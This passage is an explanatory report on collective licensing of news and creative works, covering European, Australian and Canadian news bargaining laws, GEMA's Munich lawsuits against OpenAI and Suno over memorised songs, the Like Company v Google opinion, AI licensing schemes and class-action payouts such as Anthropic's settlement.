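Springer had an interest in reporting a large loss, because publishers were also complaining to the competition authorities about Google's power. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil, 2020) provides an independent check by comparing daily visits to affected news sites with the trend at unaffected sites. Springer's outlets lost about 8% of all their visits, while the VG Media publishers as a group had no significant loss. The 8% and the 40% can both be right if about a fifth of Springer's visits came through Google search.

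VG Media's pool was also incomplete. Spiegel Online, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and others had stayed out, so Google's users could still read well-presented German news, and each member could see its traffic moving to publishers outside the pool. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled the law unenforceable because Germany had never notified the European Commission of it.

Spain tried to prevent publishers from giving in to Google as VG Media had. Its law, due to take effect in January 2015, required news aggregators to pay publishers through a collecting society. Publishers could not waive their right to this payment, so even a small website that valued traffic from Google more than the money could not offer a free licence. Google closed its Spanish news service in December 2014. The service carried no advertising, so closing it cost Google little directly, and Google search continued to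 operate in Spain.

Calzada and Gil found that the closure of Google News in Spain cut daily visits to Spanish news outlets by between 8% and 14%, with larger losses at smaller outlets. In *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (2021), Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal compared people who had used Google News with similar people who had not. After the closure, the former users read about 20% less news overall and viewed 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers took nearly all of this loss, and large ones saw no significant change.

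The two results are hard to reconcile. If only Google News users changed their habits, and they viewed only 10% fewer pages, it's unclear how outlets could lose even 8% of all their visits. Part of the explanation may be that one figure counts page views and the other counts visits, and someone who arrives from an aggregator often reads one article and leaves. Athey and colleagues also can't rule out that Google News users differed from the comparison group in some way that affected their reading that winter. In both studies, small outlets were hurt most, while the Spanish publishers who had lobbied hardest for the fee were mostly large.

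Google News came back to Spain in June 2022, after a new law allowed publishers to negotiate one by one.

### France closes one exit

The 2019 EU copyright directive gave press publishers in every member state a right like the German one. When France adopted it, Google told publishers, as it had in Germany, that it would drop their snippets unless they let it show them for free. Most agreed. But in April 2020 the French competition authority decided that this probably abused Google's dominant position. It ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith and to leave the display of articles unchanged during the talks.

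This removed Google's best threat. The authority fined Google €500 million in 2021 for not obeying the order properly, and Google later signed agreements with French publishers' associations. In 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million, partly because it had trained its chatbot Bard on publishers' articles without telling them. France had the same directive as its neighbours and roughly the same kind of publishers, so the order probably explains much of the difference. French publishers may also have had more political support, and its effect is hard to separate from the order's.

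### Australia, 2021 to 2026

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, passed in February 2021, relied on the threat of arbitration. The government could "designate" a platform, which would then have to bargain with registered news businesses, either individually or in groups. If talks failed, each side would name a figure and a panel would pick one of the two. This discourages extreme demands, since the panel is likely to reject an unreasonable figure.

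Facebook (now Meta) blocked news in Australia for about a week while parliament was debating the bill, and also took down some health and emergency service pages. The government then softened the code so that, before designating a platform, it would have to consider the platform's existing deals with publishers. Facebook restored the news, and both it and Google quickly signed deals.

The government never designated anyone, but the threat of designation was still worth about A$200 million a year, according to The Nightly's *News media bargaining code*. The Nightly's owner received some of this money. Opposition senator Sarah Henderson's *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism* puts the reported total at about A$250 million. Because the contracts are confidential, outsiders can't check either figure or see how much each newsroom got.

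Meta did not renew its three-year deals, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. The government had no good response under the code, because if it designated Meta, Meta could remove news again and owe nothing. Google did not withdraw, and the heads of Australia's main news companies credited it with having "been positive about doing deals" in a joint statement published by SBS, one of the broadcasters involved.

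In August 2026 Australia's parliament passed the News Bargaining Incentive. Large social media and search companies now owe 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue, but can reduce the bill by paying news businesses. Stan (2026), in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*, explains that the charge applies even if a platform carries no news. The Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* describes removing news from a platform as the loophole the law is meant to close.

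Suppose a platform earns A$2 billion from advertising in Australia and owes a charge of A$55 million. Under the rules described in KPMG's *Australia* (2026), each dollar it pays to a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays to a small or medium one reduces it by A$2. It could therefore eliminate the charge by paying about A$37 million to large publishers or A$27.5 million to small or medium ones. It has to pay at least eight separate news groups, and no single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge. Four large publishers could still use up the whole offset, leaving token sums for the other four, unless the tax office treated that as avoidance.

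The new deals may be worth less in total than the old ones. Maguire (2026), in *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*, reports that the charge should raise up to $215 million a year. If that is in Australian dollars, platforms could offset the whole charge with deals worth roughly A$110 million to A$140 million, compared with The Nightly's figure of A$200 million for deals under the old code.

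Any tax the platforms pay goes to newsrooms by formula. According to JWS's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, a newsroom's share depends on how many journalists and editors it employs, with extra weight for small, regional and diverse outlets. One-tenth is set aside first, and according to UTS (2026), a Sydney university, Australian Associated Press and a grants fund for very small organisations split it equally. The scheme closely resembles a collecting society's distribution plan, except that civil servants run it and the platforms owe the money even if no publisher joins anything.

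*Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), from the platforms' main trade body, CCIA, argues that a charge on platforms without news has no real connection to any benefit they get from news, and urges US policymakers to prepare trade measures in response. The point about benefit is partly fair, because the charge works more like a tax to pay for journalism than a price for a licence. That is also why no platform can escape it by dropping links. The law applies from the 2025–26 financial year, so there is no evidence yet on how many deals it will produce.

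### Canada, 2023 to 2026

Canada's Online News Act became law in June 2023. Like the Australian code, it required Google and Meta to bargain with news businesses, which could bargain as groups. Meta began blocking news for Canadian users that summer and still does, though some posts get past the block. Google threatened to do the same, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption from the act. The government had estimated that its formula would cost Google about C$172 million a year and Meta about C$60 million.

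Google pays a single body, the Canadian Journalism Collective, which shares the money among eligible newsrooms. The deal appealed to Google because it avoided bargaining and arbitration with hundreds of publishers. Federal rules cap the public broadcaster CBC's share at 7% and private broadcasters' share at 30%, and the rest goes to newspapers and online outlets. The money started to reach newsrooms only in 2025, and the agreement runs out in 2029, according to *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a post on MediaPolicy.ca, a blog that broadly supports making platforms pay.

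The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, studied the block in *Old News, New Reality* (2024). Canadian outlets lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram in a year, an almost inevitable result of Meta removing their posts. Their engagement across all social media fell by about 43%, which is more informative because it suggests that they could not replace the lost audience elsewhere. Some of the decline would probably have happened without the block, since Meta was also showing less news in other countries. Outside estimates that Reuters reported in August 2023 showed almost no change in how much Canadians used Facebook, which suggests that Meta could do without Canadian news.

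Meta now seems close to an exemption from Canada's Online News Act without paying. The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) relays a report by the news site Politico, based on one unnamed official, that Meta offered to stop blocking news, seek commercial deals with publishers and fund two jobs at the Canadian Journalism Collective in return for an exemption. The proposal was part of wider trade talks with the United States, which Canada broke off in August 2026. A Meta official told Politico in November that the company hoped to have news back by the end of the year as part of a trade agreement. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interpreted this as a pressure tactic.

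*Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter from Unifor, a large union with media members, asked the culture minister on December 2 to reject any deal worth less than Google's. It says that 142 local news outlets have closed in Canada in five years. Google's payments covered only the end of that period, and nobody knows how many outlets would have closed without them. The government seems to be moving towards public money. Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, counts about $1.5 billion for culture and news in the 2026 budget and concludes that Ottawa has largely abandoned its plan to make the platforms pay.

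Canada is the closest to a controlled comparison among these cases, because Google and Meta faced the same law at the same time, and Google agreed to pay for news while Meta did not. Google needs to be able to answer any search, including searches for news, whereas Meta's users mostly come for posts from friends and entertainers. If this explains the difference, a collective body gets paid when its material is part of what the platform's users came for. But the companies differed in other ways too. Google was already facing antitrust cases in the United States and may have wanted to avoid another public fight.

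### How an AI developer differs

In Spain and Canada, a platform owed money only for something it was doing at the time, so it could avoid further payments by stopping. But an AI developer that copied a library of novels in 2021 can't remove the claim by stopping now. Its position is closer to that of YouTube, whose 2016 licence also covered the previous seven years. Such a claim has value only if the copying was unlawful, a question GEMA has since taken to court in cases against AI developers.

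Withholding content is weaker against an AI developer than against a platform like YouTube, partly because a trained model keeps what it learned. The loss is also harder to notice. YouTube's viewers in Germany could see at once that a video was missing, but if a later model is slightly worse at German lyrics, most users won't notice or know why.

Developers also have substitutes for licensed material. DACS, a British society for visual artists, owns a bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, some of which exist nowhere else. Its head of policy, Reema Selhi, told the Communications and Digital Committee that no AI company had been willing to pay for it because they thought they could probably get such material free elsewhere. DACS is a seller, but it has little reason to exaggerate how few buyers it has. Newton-Rex said at the same hearing that developers do license material they can't find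 online, and that some sign deals to avoid being sued.

Publishers lose no traffic by refusing to let a developer train on their articles, whereas VG Media's members gave in because Google sent them readers. This advantage shrinks when the same company runs both the search engine and the AI model. As of 2025, a publisher that wanted to stay out of Google's AI summaries also had to restrict how its pages appeared in ordinary search results.

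The news laws mostly don't cover AI companies. Australia's charge applies to a search engine that uses a language model to summarise its results, but not to a chatbot that answers without searching the internet. According to JWS, the definition also excludes any search service that relies solely or primarily on language models. If people move from search engines to chatbots, the revenue subject to the charge will shrink. MediaPolicy.ca notes that a Canadian parliamentary committee has asked the government to consider updating the Online News Act for AI. The blog also expects that Meta, once exempt, would license news for its AI products from publishers it chooses and largely dictate the price. Such deals could take the largest publishers out of any future pool.

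If a collecting society's mandates cover AI training, the German escrow rule might let a developer legally train on the whole catalogue immediately, while the arbitration board spent years setting the price. Nobody has tested this. Members who want to be able to refuse would be safer keeping AI training out of their mandates, or joining only a licence like the CLA's, which covers only those who opt in.

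## Test cases: collecting societies against AI developers

Before it went to court over AI, GEMA amended its contracts with members so that it could opt their works out of the EU's text and data mining exception, and then announced the opt-out on its website. It sued OpenAI in November 2024 and Suno, an American company whose software generates music, two months later. Both lawsuits were test cases over a handful of famous songs, and GEMA hoped for rulings it could use to license the rest of its catalogue.

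### Nine song lyrics: GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA's lawyers had to prove that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics without being able to inspect the models. They turned off ChatGPT's web search, so that it couldn't look the words up, and asked for the lyrics of nine German songs. The questions were simple, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", a pop hit from 2013. In some tests they used customised versions of ChatGPT instructed to act as a lyrics expert, according to TechnoLlama, the blog of the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz. ChatGPT produced 25 consecutive words of "36 Grad" and a little over 70 words of "Über den Wolken", but for some other songs only about 15 words, with mistakes.

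On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI on nearly every point. The judges thought the matches between ChatGPT's answers and the song lyrics were too long and complex to be a coincidence, so the models must have memorised the lyrics. They then treated memorisation as a form of copying (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). A model holds numbers rather than text, but a compressed music file doesn't look like a song either, and copyright law still counts it as a copy. The judges rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and gives different answers each time. They also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, because it controlled the system and the users had typed only simple requests.

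The judges rejected OpenAI's defence under the mining exception on narrower grounds than some commentators suggested. They divided training into stages. The exception covers the copies a developer makes while collecting web pages and converting them into machine-readable text, and extracting statistical patterns from that text isn't copying. But a model that memorises a lyric keeps a lasting copy that the analysis didn't need, and the exception doesn't cover that copy. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, therefore argues that the judgment confirms that the exception covers training when the model doesn't memorise. On the judges' reasoning, GEMA would have won even without its opt-out, although they accepted the opt-out as valid.

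The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in ChatGPT's answers, and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also tell GEMA how much it copied and how much revenue it earned from the copying, and pay damages, though the court did not set the amount. The judges dismissed only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

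OpenAI can easily obey the part of the order about answers. When Guadamuz asked ChatGPT for the words of "Über den Wolken" after the ruling, it refused on copyright grounds. The part about the models is harder to obey, because filtering the answers leaves the memorised lyrics in the models. Taken literally, that part might force OpenAI to retrain or withdraw them. The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several newer models, so it would lose much less by withdrawing those two now than in 2024. A newer model that had memorised the same lyrics could also break the order.

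The judgment isn't final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Hogan Lovells' case summary, lists the case as pending there. German law usually lets the winner enforce a judgment during an appeal if it deposits security. But if the appeal succeeds, the winner has to compensate the loser for harm caused by enforcement, so GEMA would be risking its members' money.

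### Six songs: GEMA v Suno

Suno turns a short written description into a finished recording. GEMA's case against it concerned the melody, harmony and rhythm of six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno admitted that it had trained its models on all six, so GEMA did not have to prove that, but it still had to show that the models had kept the songs.

For each song, GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but gave no instructions about the tune. They repeated each song's prompt between four and 176 times, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Suno argued that these narrow prompts had caused the similarities. The judges replied that the prompts contained no music, and that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the result.

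The judges seem right that the test proves the system had retained "Daddy Cool", since a system that had not would be very unlikely to compose it in 176 attempts. The test is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users receive a copy, which could matter a great deal for damages. If a recognisable tune appeared once in 176 tries, the rate would be about 0.6%, and few users type in the complete lyrics of an old hit.

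The court ruled on 31 July 2026, again mostly in GEMA's favour. It repeated its distinction between preparing data and memorising it. It also held that Suno couldn't rely on the mining exception for these songs, because the exception requires lawful access. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by "stream ripping", which bypasses a technical lock designed to prevent downloads. This second ground would survive if a higher court rejected the memorisation theory, but it only applies to developers who obtained their data in a similar way.

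Suno also argued that publishing a summary of its training data, as the EU's AI Act requires, satisfied its copyright duties. The court disagreed because the summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights. It also rejected the argument that requiring a licence would violate Suno's freedom to conduct a business. The court's most far-reaching finding was that merely offering the models to the public infringed copyright. If that finding stands, Suno can't avoid infringement by filtering the models' output.

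GEMA had an advantage over a single songwriter because German law gives collecting societies a special venue for cases about the rights they manage, as King (2026) reports in the legal magazine JUVE Patent. The Munich judges used this rule to decide, under American law, that Suno's copying in the United States wasn't fair use. Two American cases, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, went the other way in 2025, but the finished models in those cases had not reproduced the works for users. An American court doesn't have to follow a German reading of American law, though, and in 2026 the US government said it considers training on copyrighted works lawful, as Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation* notes.

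The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs and using them for training, to disclose the revenue connected with the infringement, and to pay damages in an amount yet to be set. According to King, the judgment was not yet enforceable when delivered, and Suno was considering an appeal.

### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the mining exception means, and its first case about generative AI came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs several news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The company's main example was an article about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini, when asked to summarise the article, described a special 25-metre pool that the article had never mentioned.

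Like Company relied on the EU's press publishers' right, which covers the online use of articles by internet services, and didn't claim copyright. In 2025 the Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about chatbot answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The judges often follow an Advocate General's opinion but don't have to, and they have not set a date for their judgment.

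Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of them. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added that developers may generally train on protected works under the mining exception. They must have lawful access to the works, which rules out pirate sites, and respect opt-outs.

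His view of chatbot answers is more useful to publishers. A chatbot that looks up an article and uses it in an answer may infringe if it got past a paywall or other block, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. It is free to repeat the facts. The dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe under this test, since Gemini made up much of it.

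The Munich judges had declined to refer their own question to the Court of Justice, partly because they thought the Hungarian case would clarify the law. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice, it could decide that case without saying whether a memorised song falls outside the exception. OpenAI's appeal might then settle that question. Szpunar also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

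The opinion's treatment of opt-outs may matter most to collecting societies. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may copy from a website, as a valid way to object. He thinks even a sentence in a site's terms might suffice if current crawlers can reliably understand it. But songwriters don't run most of the websites that show their lyrics, and a crawler that visits a fan site doesn't encounter the notice on GEMA's own site. If only opt-outs on the copied site counted, much of GEMA's repertoire would be unprotected. The Munich judges had criticised robots.txt on similar grounds, because it applies to folders rather than individual works.

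Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion from a competition lawyer's point of view. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them unsourced, and says that no competition authority has found the central one, that publishers can bargain with Google, to be true. German publishers gave Google free licences in 2014, which probably supports his criticism.

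### Objections to the Munich rulings

Guadamuz accepts that a model infringes copyright when it reproduces a lyric. But he objects to the court's inference, from a few outputs, that training is unlawful whenever a developer can't prevent memorisation. Models sometimes memorise works but often don't, so he would judge developers by what their systems produce. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* similarly objects that the court drew broad conclusions about AI training from a curated set of examples. GEMA did choose the examples, as claimants always do. The evidence seems good enough for the nine songs but weak for anything beyond them.

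A second objection, shared by many experts, is that a model doesn't store works at all, because the information is scattered across its parameters and comes together only in response to a prompt. In November 2025, a week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London found in a case brought by Getty Images that an image generator didn't store copies of the pictures it had learned from. The two courts considered different systems and evidence, so both findings could be correct. But if a model can reproduce a song word for word, it's hard to see why it should matter how the song is spread across its parameters.

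*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues that the exception should cover memorisation because it is an accidental by-product of lawful analysis. This would work for a rare slip, but it's less convincing if a developer knows that its model recites popular songs and sells access to it anyway. Others think the Munich court was too generous to developers. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the mining exceptions don't cover the whole process of building a model.

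Guadamuz also points out that anyone can find these lyrics through a search engine. This is weak as a defence, because one site's copying doesn't excuse another's, and some lyrics sites pay for a licence. His doubt that songwriters will ever see much money from the case is harder to answer.

### Why a few songs don't price a repertoire

GEMA says it represents more than 100,000 members and over two million rightsholders worldwide, but the two judgments cover only 14 different songs, with "Atemlos" appearing in both. The court can infer from a chorus that a model memorised that song, but not that it memorised the rest of GEMA's repertoire. Models tend to memorise works that appear many times in their training data. GEMA chose songs that are widely known in Germany, which made success likelier but the songs less typical. In GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, its general counsel,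 Kai Welp, says recent research suggests these cases are "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the court didn't measure how many other songs were memorised.

If a music generator earned €50 million a year in Germany and GEMA were entitled to the 30% it asks for, the whole repertoire would earn €15 million a year. If the model drew equally on 500,000 GEMA songs, each would earn €30, and the six songs in the Suno case would earn €180 together. Hits would earn more, but even at a hundred times the average the six would earn €18,000, far less than the lawsuit must have cost. Only a body that expects to license the other songs has a reason to pay for such a case.

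The developer will then argue about how many songs should count. If it shows that its model memorised only 1% of the repertoire, it can say that the mining exception covered the other 99% and that it owes €150,000 rather than €15 million. GEMA would answer that its opt-out applies to a song whether or not the model memorised it. So the memorisation rulings helped GEMA win these cases, but most of the money may depend on whether the courts accept a collecting society's opt-out for its whole repertoire. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what makes an opt-out valid.

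German courts often set damages for copyright infringement by asking what licence fee reasonable parties would have agreed. This is difficult when hardly anyone has agreed a fee. If GEMA could show a dozen signed licences at 30%, it would have a strong argument for that rate, but for now it has only its own price list. The disclosure orders will help a little by revealing the revenue to which a rate might apply.

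### The licences on offer

GEMA published its AI licence in September 2024, two months before it sued OpenAI. According to GEMA's *Two components*, a company that offers generative AI in Germany would pay 30% of its net income from the service, wherever it trained its models. GEMA counts subscription fees, so "net income" seems to mean revenue rather than profit. A company with little or no such income would pay a minimum based on how much its system generates. The second component covers later uses of the generated music, such as when a shop plays it in the background. Songwriters would get at least what they would have received for music made by people.

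GEMA's opening price of 30% is high. Pandora paid ASCAP 1.85% of its revenue, although it also paid other bodies, and playing songs is a different use from generating music that competes with them. Record companies own separate rights in the recordings and would want their own share. GEMA's description of the licence does not name any company that has accepted it.

According to GEMA, Suno didn't respond to its repeated requests to take a licence. But Suno signed a deal with Warner Music at the end of 2025, after Warner had sued it. For a developer, one contract with the owner of a huge catalogue of recordings is simpler than a percentage deal with a national society, and it also ends a lawsuit. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) cites a British Film Institute count of more than 79 individual licensing agreements between March 2023 and February 2025.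 It argues that societies lack bargaining power when the large AI companies can negotiate directly with large suppliers of content. The same kind of incomplete pool hurt the German news publishers, with the biggest members leaving first.

Sweden's music society, STIM, has had more success, though on a small scale. In September 2025 it announced the first collective licence for training AI on music. The first company to use it was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets fans make covers and AI-generated songs. CISAC, the international federation of collecting societies, says in *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* that the launch involved two start-ups and a deliberately limited repertoire. Songwriters would earn both when a company trains on their songs and when people listen to the results.

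The licence requires the company to use attribution technology from an independent supplier, and STIM's preferred supplier is Sureel. The software estimates which human songs influenced each generated song. If a generated song earned €10 in royalties and the software estimated one human song's influence at 2%, that song's writers would receive 20 cents. Societies could then avoid the kind of guesswork they use to divide up a bar's fee.

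It's difficult to check a supplier's estimates, because a model's output depends on all its training data at once and nobody can observe the true influence of one song. Researchers can test such methods by removing a song from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results, but doing this for a whole catalogue would be very expensive. A songwriter who disagreed with a 2% estimate would have trouble proving that it should be 4%. Even so, a rough and consistent estimate might be fairer than dividing the money by radio play.

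In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced an opt-in licence for training AI on text. Its 2026 agreement with Australia's Copyright Agency instead lets employees of licensed businesses and public bodies copy published material into AI prompts (CLA 2026). An office worker needs this permission to paste a journal article into a chatbot and ask for a summary, whereas a developer needs the training licence to train a model on a million articles. The workplace permission is easier to sell because companies already buy copying licences from these societies, but the money comes from AI users rather than developers. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center sells a collective AI licence.

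According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, a 2025 EU Council questionnaire found that licensing of works by collecting societies for AI training "remains rare in the EU". The announcements by GEMA, STIM and the CLA don't give any sum that a member has received for AI training, and GEMA's court victories haven't yet produced any damages. STIM cites a CISAC forecast that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' revenue by 2028. CISAC has an interest in the answer, but even if the true figure is half that, a pilot with two start-ups won't replace the lost income.

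### Voluntary, extended and statutory licences

All the licences above are voluntary, so they cover only people who have given a society the relevant mandate. Small and independent creators are the least likely to have heard of a scheme or to have time to join it. The developer therefore pays for an incomplete catalogue and can still be sued by anyone outside it. Governments could complete the catalogue in several ways.

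| Type of scheme | Whose works it covers | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Members who have agreed to it | Any creator, by staying out |
| Extended licence | Members and similar non-members | Any non-member, by opting out |
| Mandatory collective management | Everyone with the right in question | The society, but not individual creators |
| Statutory licence | Everyone whose works the law names | Nobody |

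Broadcasters and schools in the Nordic countries have used extended licences for decades. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets other member states adopt them where asking each owner would be impractical. The society must represent a significant number of creators, treat non-members equally, publicise the scheme and let anyone leave easily. These safeguards were partly a response to a 2016 ruling by the Court of Justice against a French scheme for out-of-print books, because the scheme didn't ensure that authors knew about it.

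An extended licence would greatly increase a society's coverage. But like Newton-Rex's opt-out scheme, it would probably include many people who had missed the notice or not understood it. Spain's culture ministry proposed extended licences for AI training in late 2024 and withdrew the plan in January 2025, after many creators objected. An extended licence also normally applies in only one country, so a developer would need one from each country.

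Under mandatory collective management, creators can exercise a right only through a society, but the society can still refuse a licence, which it could not do under a statutory licence. This difference is smaller in Germany, where societies have a duty to license.

A statutory licence lets developers use every work the law covers if they pay the official price. No developer can play one rightsholder off against another, and an unknown poet gets the same right to payment as a famous novelist. But creators lose the right to refuse. In Merges's terms, the state replaces a property rule with a liability rule. Creators also depend on the government to set a fair price.

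### The Berne three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries allow copying without permission only in certain special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. This test doesn't affect voluntary licences, because the owners have given permission. Defenders of extended licences argue that the same applies to these licences, because owners can opt out. Critics reply that Berne forbids making protection depend on a formality such as sending in an objection.

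A statutory licence for AI training could fail the first requirement, that it be a special case, because training may use almost any work ever published. A World Trade Organization panel has interpreted "special cases" to require exceptions that are clearly defined and narrow. The Kluwer Copyright Blog points out, however, that exceptions for private copying also affect huge numbers of works and survive. A statute that defined its purpose and beneficiaries precisely enough might survive too.

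Whether a licence conflicts with the normal exploitation of a work depends largely on whether it covers only training or also the model's output. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben argues that the benchmark should be the individual work, and one novel in a training set of millions earns very little from being there. That low value deprives a single novelist of leverage, and it also weakens her case that the licence conflicts with normal exploitation. The conflict would be much more serious if the licence also allowed the model's output to compete with her novels. But a licence that excluded output would lack much of what the developer wanted to buy, because reciting a licensed lyric in the output could still infringe.

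Senftleben thinks fair payment may be enough to avoid unreasonable prejudice if authors can also opt out. A statutory licence removes that option. The Kluwer Copyright Blog concludes that a licence narrow enough to pass the test would probably give developers too little legal certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would probably fail it. This seems a little too simple, since a country could combine a narrow training licence with ordinary licences for output, but it does explain why no such scheme is an easy solution. Senftleben also objects on practical grounds that charging developers at the training stage makes them pay before they have earned anything.

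EU law may also impose limits. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar gave his opinion on a Belgian law that entitles authors and performers to payment from streaming services through collecting societies, even after they have sold their exclusive rights. He thought such a payment right acceptable in principle, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), provided that creators can allow free use and services do not have to pay twice for the same thing. Press publishers must also remain able to refuse the use of their articles or give them away. If the Court agrees, an EU country would find it difficult to copy Spain's 2014 rule, which barred publishers from waiving their fee from Google.

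### Two proposals, from Strasbourg and Delhi

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution that favours voluntary collective licences, negotiated sector by sector. It asks the European Commission to require full transparency from AI companies and to have the EU's intellectual property office manage opt-outs. If a company was not transparent, the law would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. The resolution has no legal force, and only the Commission can propose a law to implement it.

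That presumption might help societies more than any rule about licences. GEMA spent months proving that Suno's models had memorised six songs, which it could do only because the models reproduced them. Under the presumption, a company that wouldn't disclose its training data would have to show that it had not used a society's repertoire. A single register of opt-outs would also solve GEMA's problem with other people's websites, if a society could enter its whole repertoire at once. Neither measure would force a developer to pay if it disclosed everything and respected every opt-out.

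India's proposal goes much further. In December 2025 a committee convened by the government's industry department recommended a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to without asking permission, and creators could not opt out. Once the resulting systems earned money, developers would pay royalties as a share of revenue, at rates set by a government-appointed committee. A central body made up of collecting societies and similar organisations would collect and distribute the royalties, including to creators who belong to no society. Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, dissented and argued for an exception for text and data mining instead.

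This answers Senftleben's objection to upfront charges, and it avoids the free-rider problem, since no creator can gain by staying out. It also gives a start-up access to the same works as OpenAI on the same terms. But the new body couldn't withhold works from developers if it disliked the price. The government's committee would decide its income, and foreign developers would have good reason to lobby that committee. A writer who objects to AI training altogether couldn't prevent the use of her work, and she would have to register to receive a payment she never wanted. The collecting body would still need to find out whose works each model had used.

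## Payment records: what class actions have delivered

GEMA's victories in Munich had brought songwriters no money by late 2026, but an American class action had started to pay authors. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported first payments of $2,203.56 a book in the last week of November, to people whose works Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Each book should eventually bring in more than $3,100. Most class actions pay far less, and most of the people they cover receive nothing.

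### How a class action works

A class action starts with a complaint by one or a few named plaintiffs. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge then decides whether they can sue for everyone else. The class must be too large for its members to join the case one by one, their claims must share a legal or factual question, and the named plaintiffs must be typical members who will represent the rest fairly. In a suit for damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones. For example, whether a company downloaded files from a pirate site is a shared question, but whether users understood a privacy setting may have to be decided user by user, and a court can't hear testimony from a million users.

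This step, called certification, often decides how much leverage the plaintiffs have, because it turns a case about a few people's small claims into one where a single trial could cost the defendant billions. Defendants can ask an appeals court to review certification straight away, and Anthropic had already done so when it settled.

The lawyers must then send class members the best practicable notice, usually by post or email, and advertise to reach people they can't find. The notice explains the case and gives a deadline for opting out. Someone who opts out gets nothing from the case but can still sue alone. Most cases settle before certification, so people usually learn about the class and the settlement from the same notice.

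A judge must approve a class action settlement because the defendant wants to pay as little as possible, and the lawyers for the class may prefer a quick fee to a risky trial. The judge reviews the deal before class members are notified, then holds a fairness hearing where they can object. The judge can approve or reject the deal but can't rewrite it, though a threat to reject it can improve the terms. In September 2025 William Alsup, the first judge in the Anthropic case, held back his approval until the lawyers produced a final list of books and a clearer claims process.

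The judge also sets the lawyers' fee, often about a quarter of the fund. The judge can instead use the "lodestar" method, which multiplies the hours worked by an hourly rate and then by a multiplier based on the case's risk and results. For 10,000 hours at $800 an hour and a multiplier of 2, the fee would be $16 million. A quarter of a $1 billion fund would be $250 million for the same work.

Finally, an administrator distributes the money. If the defendant knows who its victims are and what it owes them, the administrator can send payments directly. Otherwise people have to file claims. Depending on the settlement, unclaimed money goes to the other claimants, to a charity or back to the defendant.

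### How many people claim

Few people file claims in consumer class actions. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven large settlement administrators to hand over data on their biggest consumer settlements, mostly from 2013 to 2015. The resulting report, *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), covers 149 cases. In the median case that required claims, 9% of the people who received a notice filed a claim. The average weighted by the number of notices was 4%, because the largest settlements tended to have the lowest rates. Brian Fitzpatrick, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, called the FTC's study the best on claims rates "by far", according to Bloomberg Law's *Class Settlement Portal, Other Innovations Could Improve Payouts* (2019).

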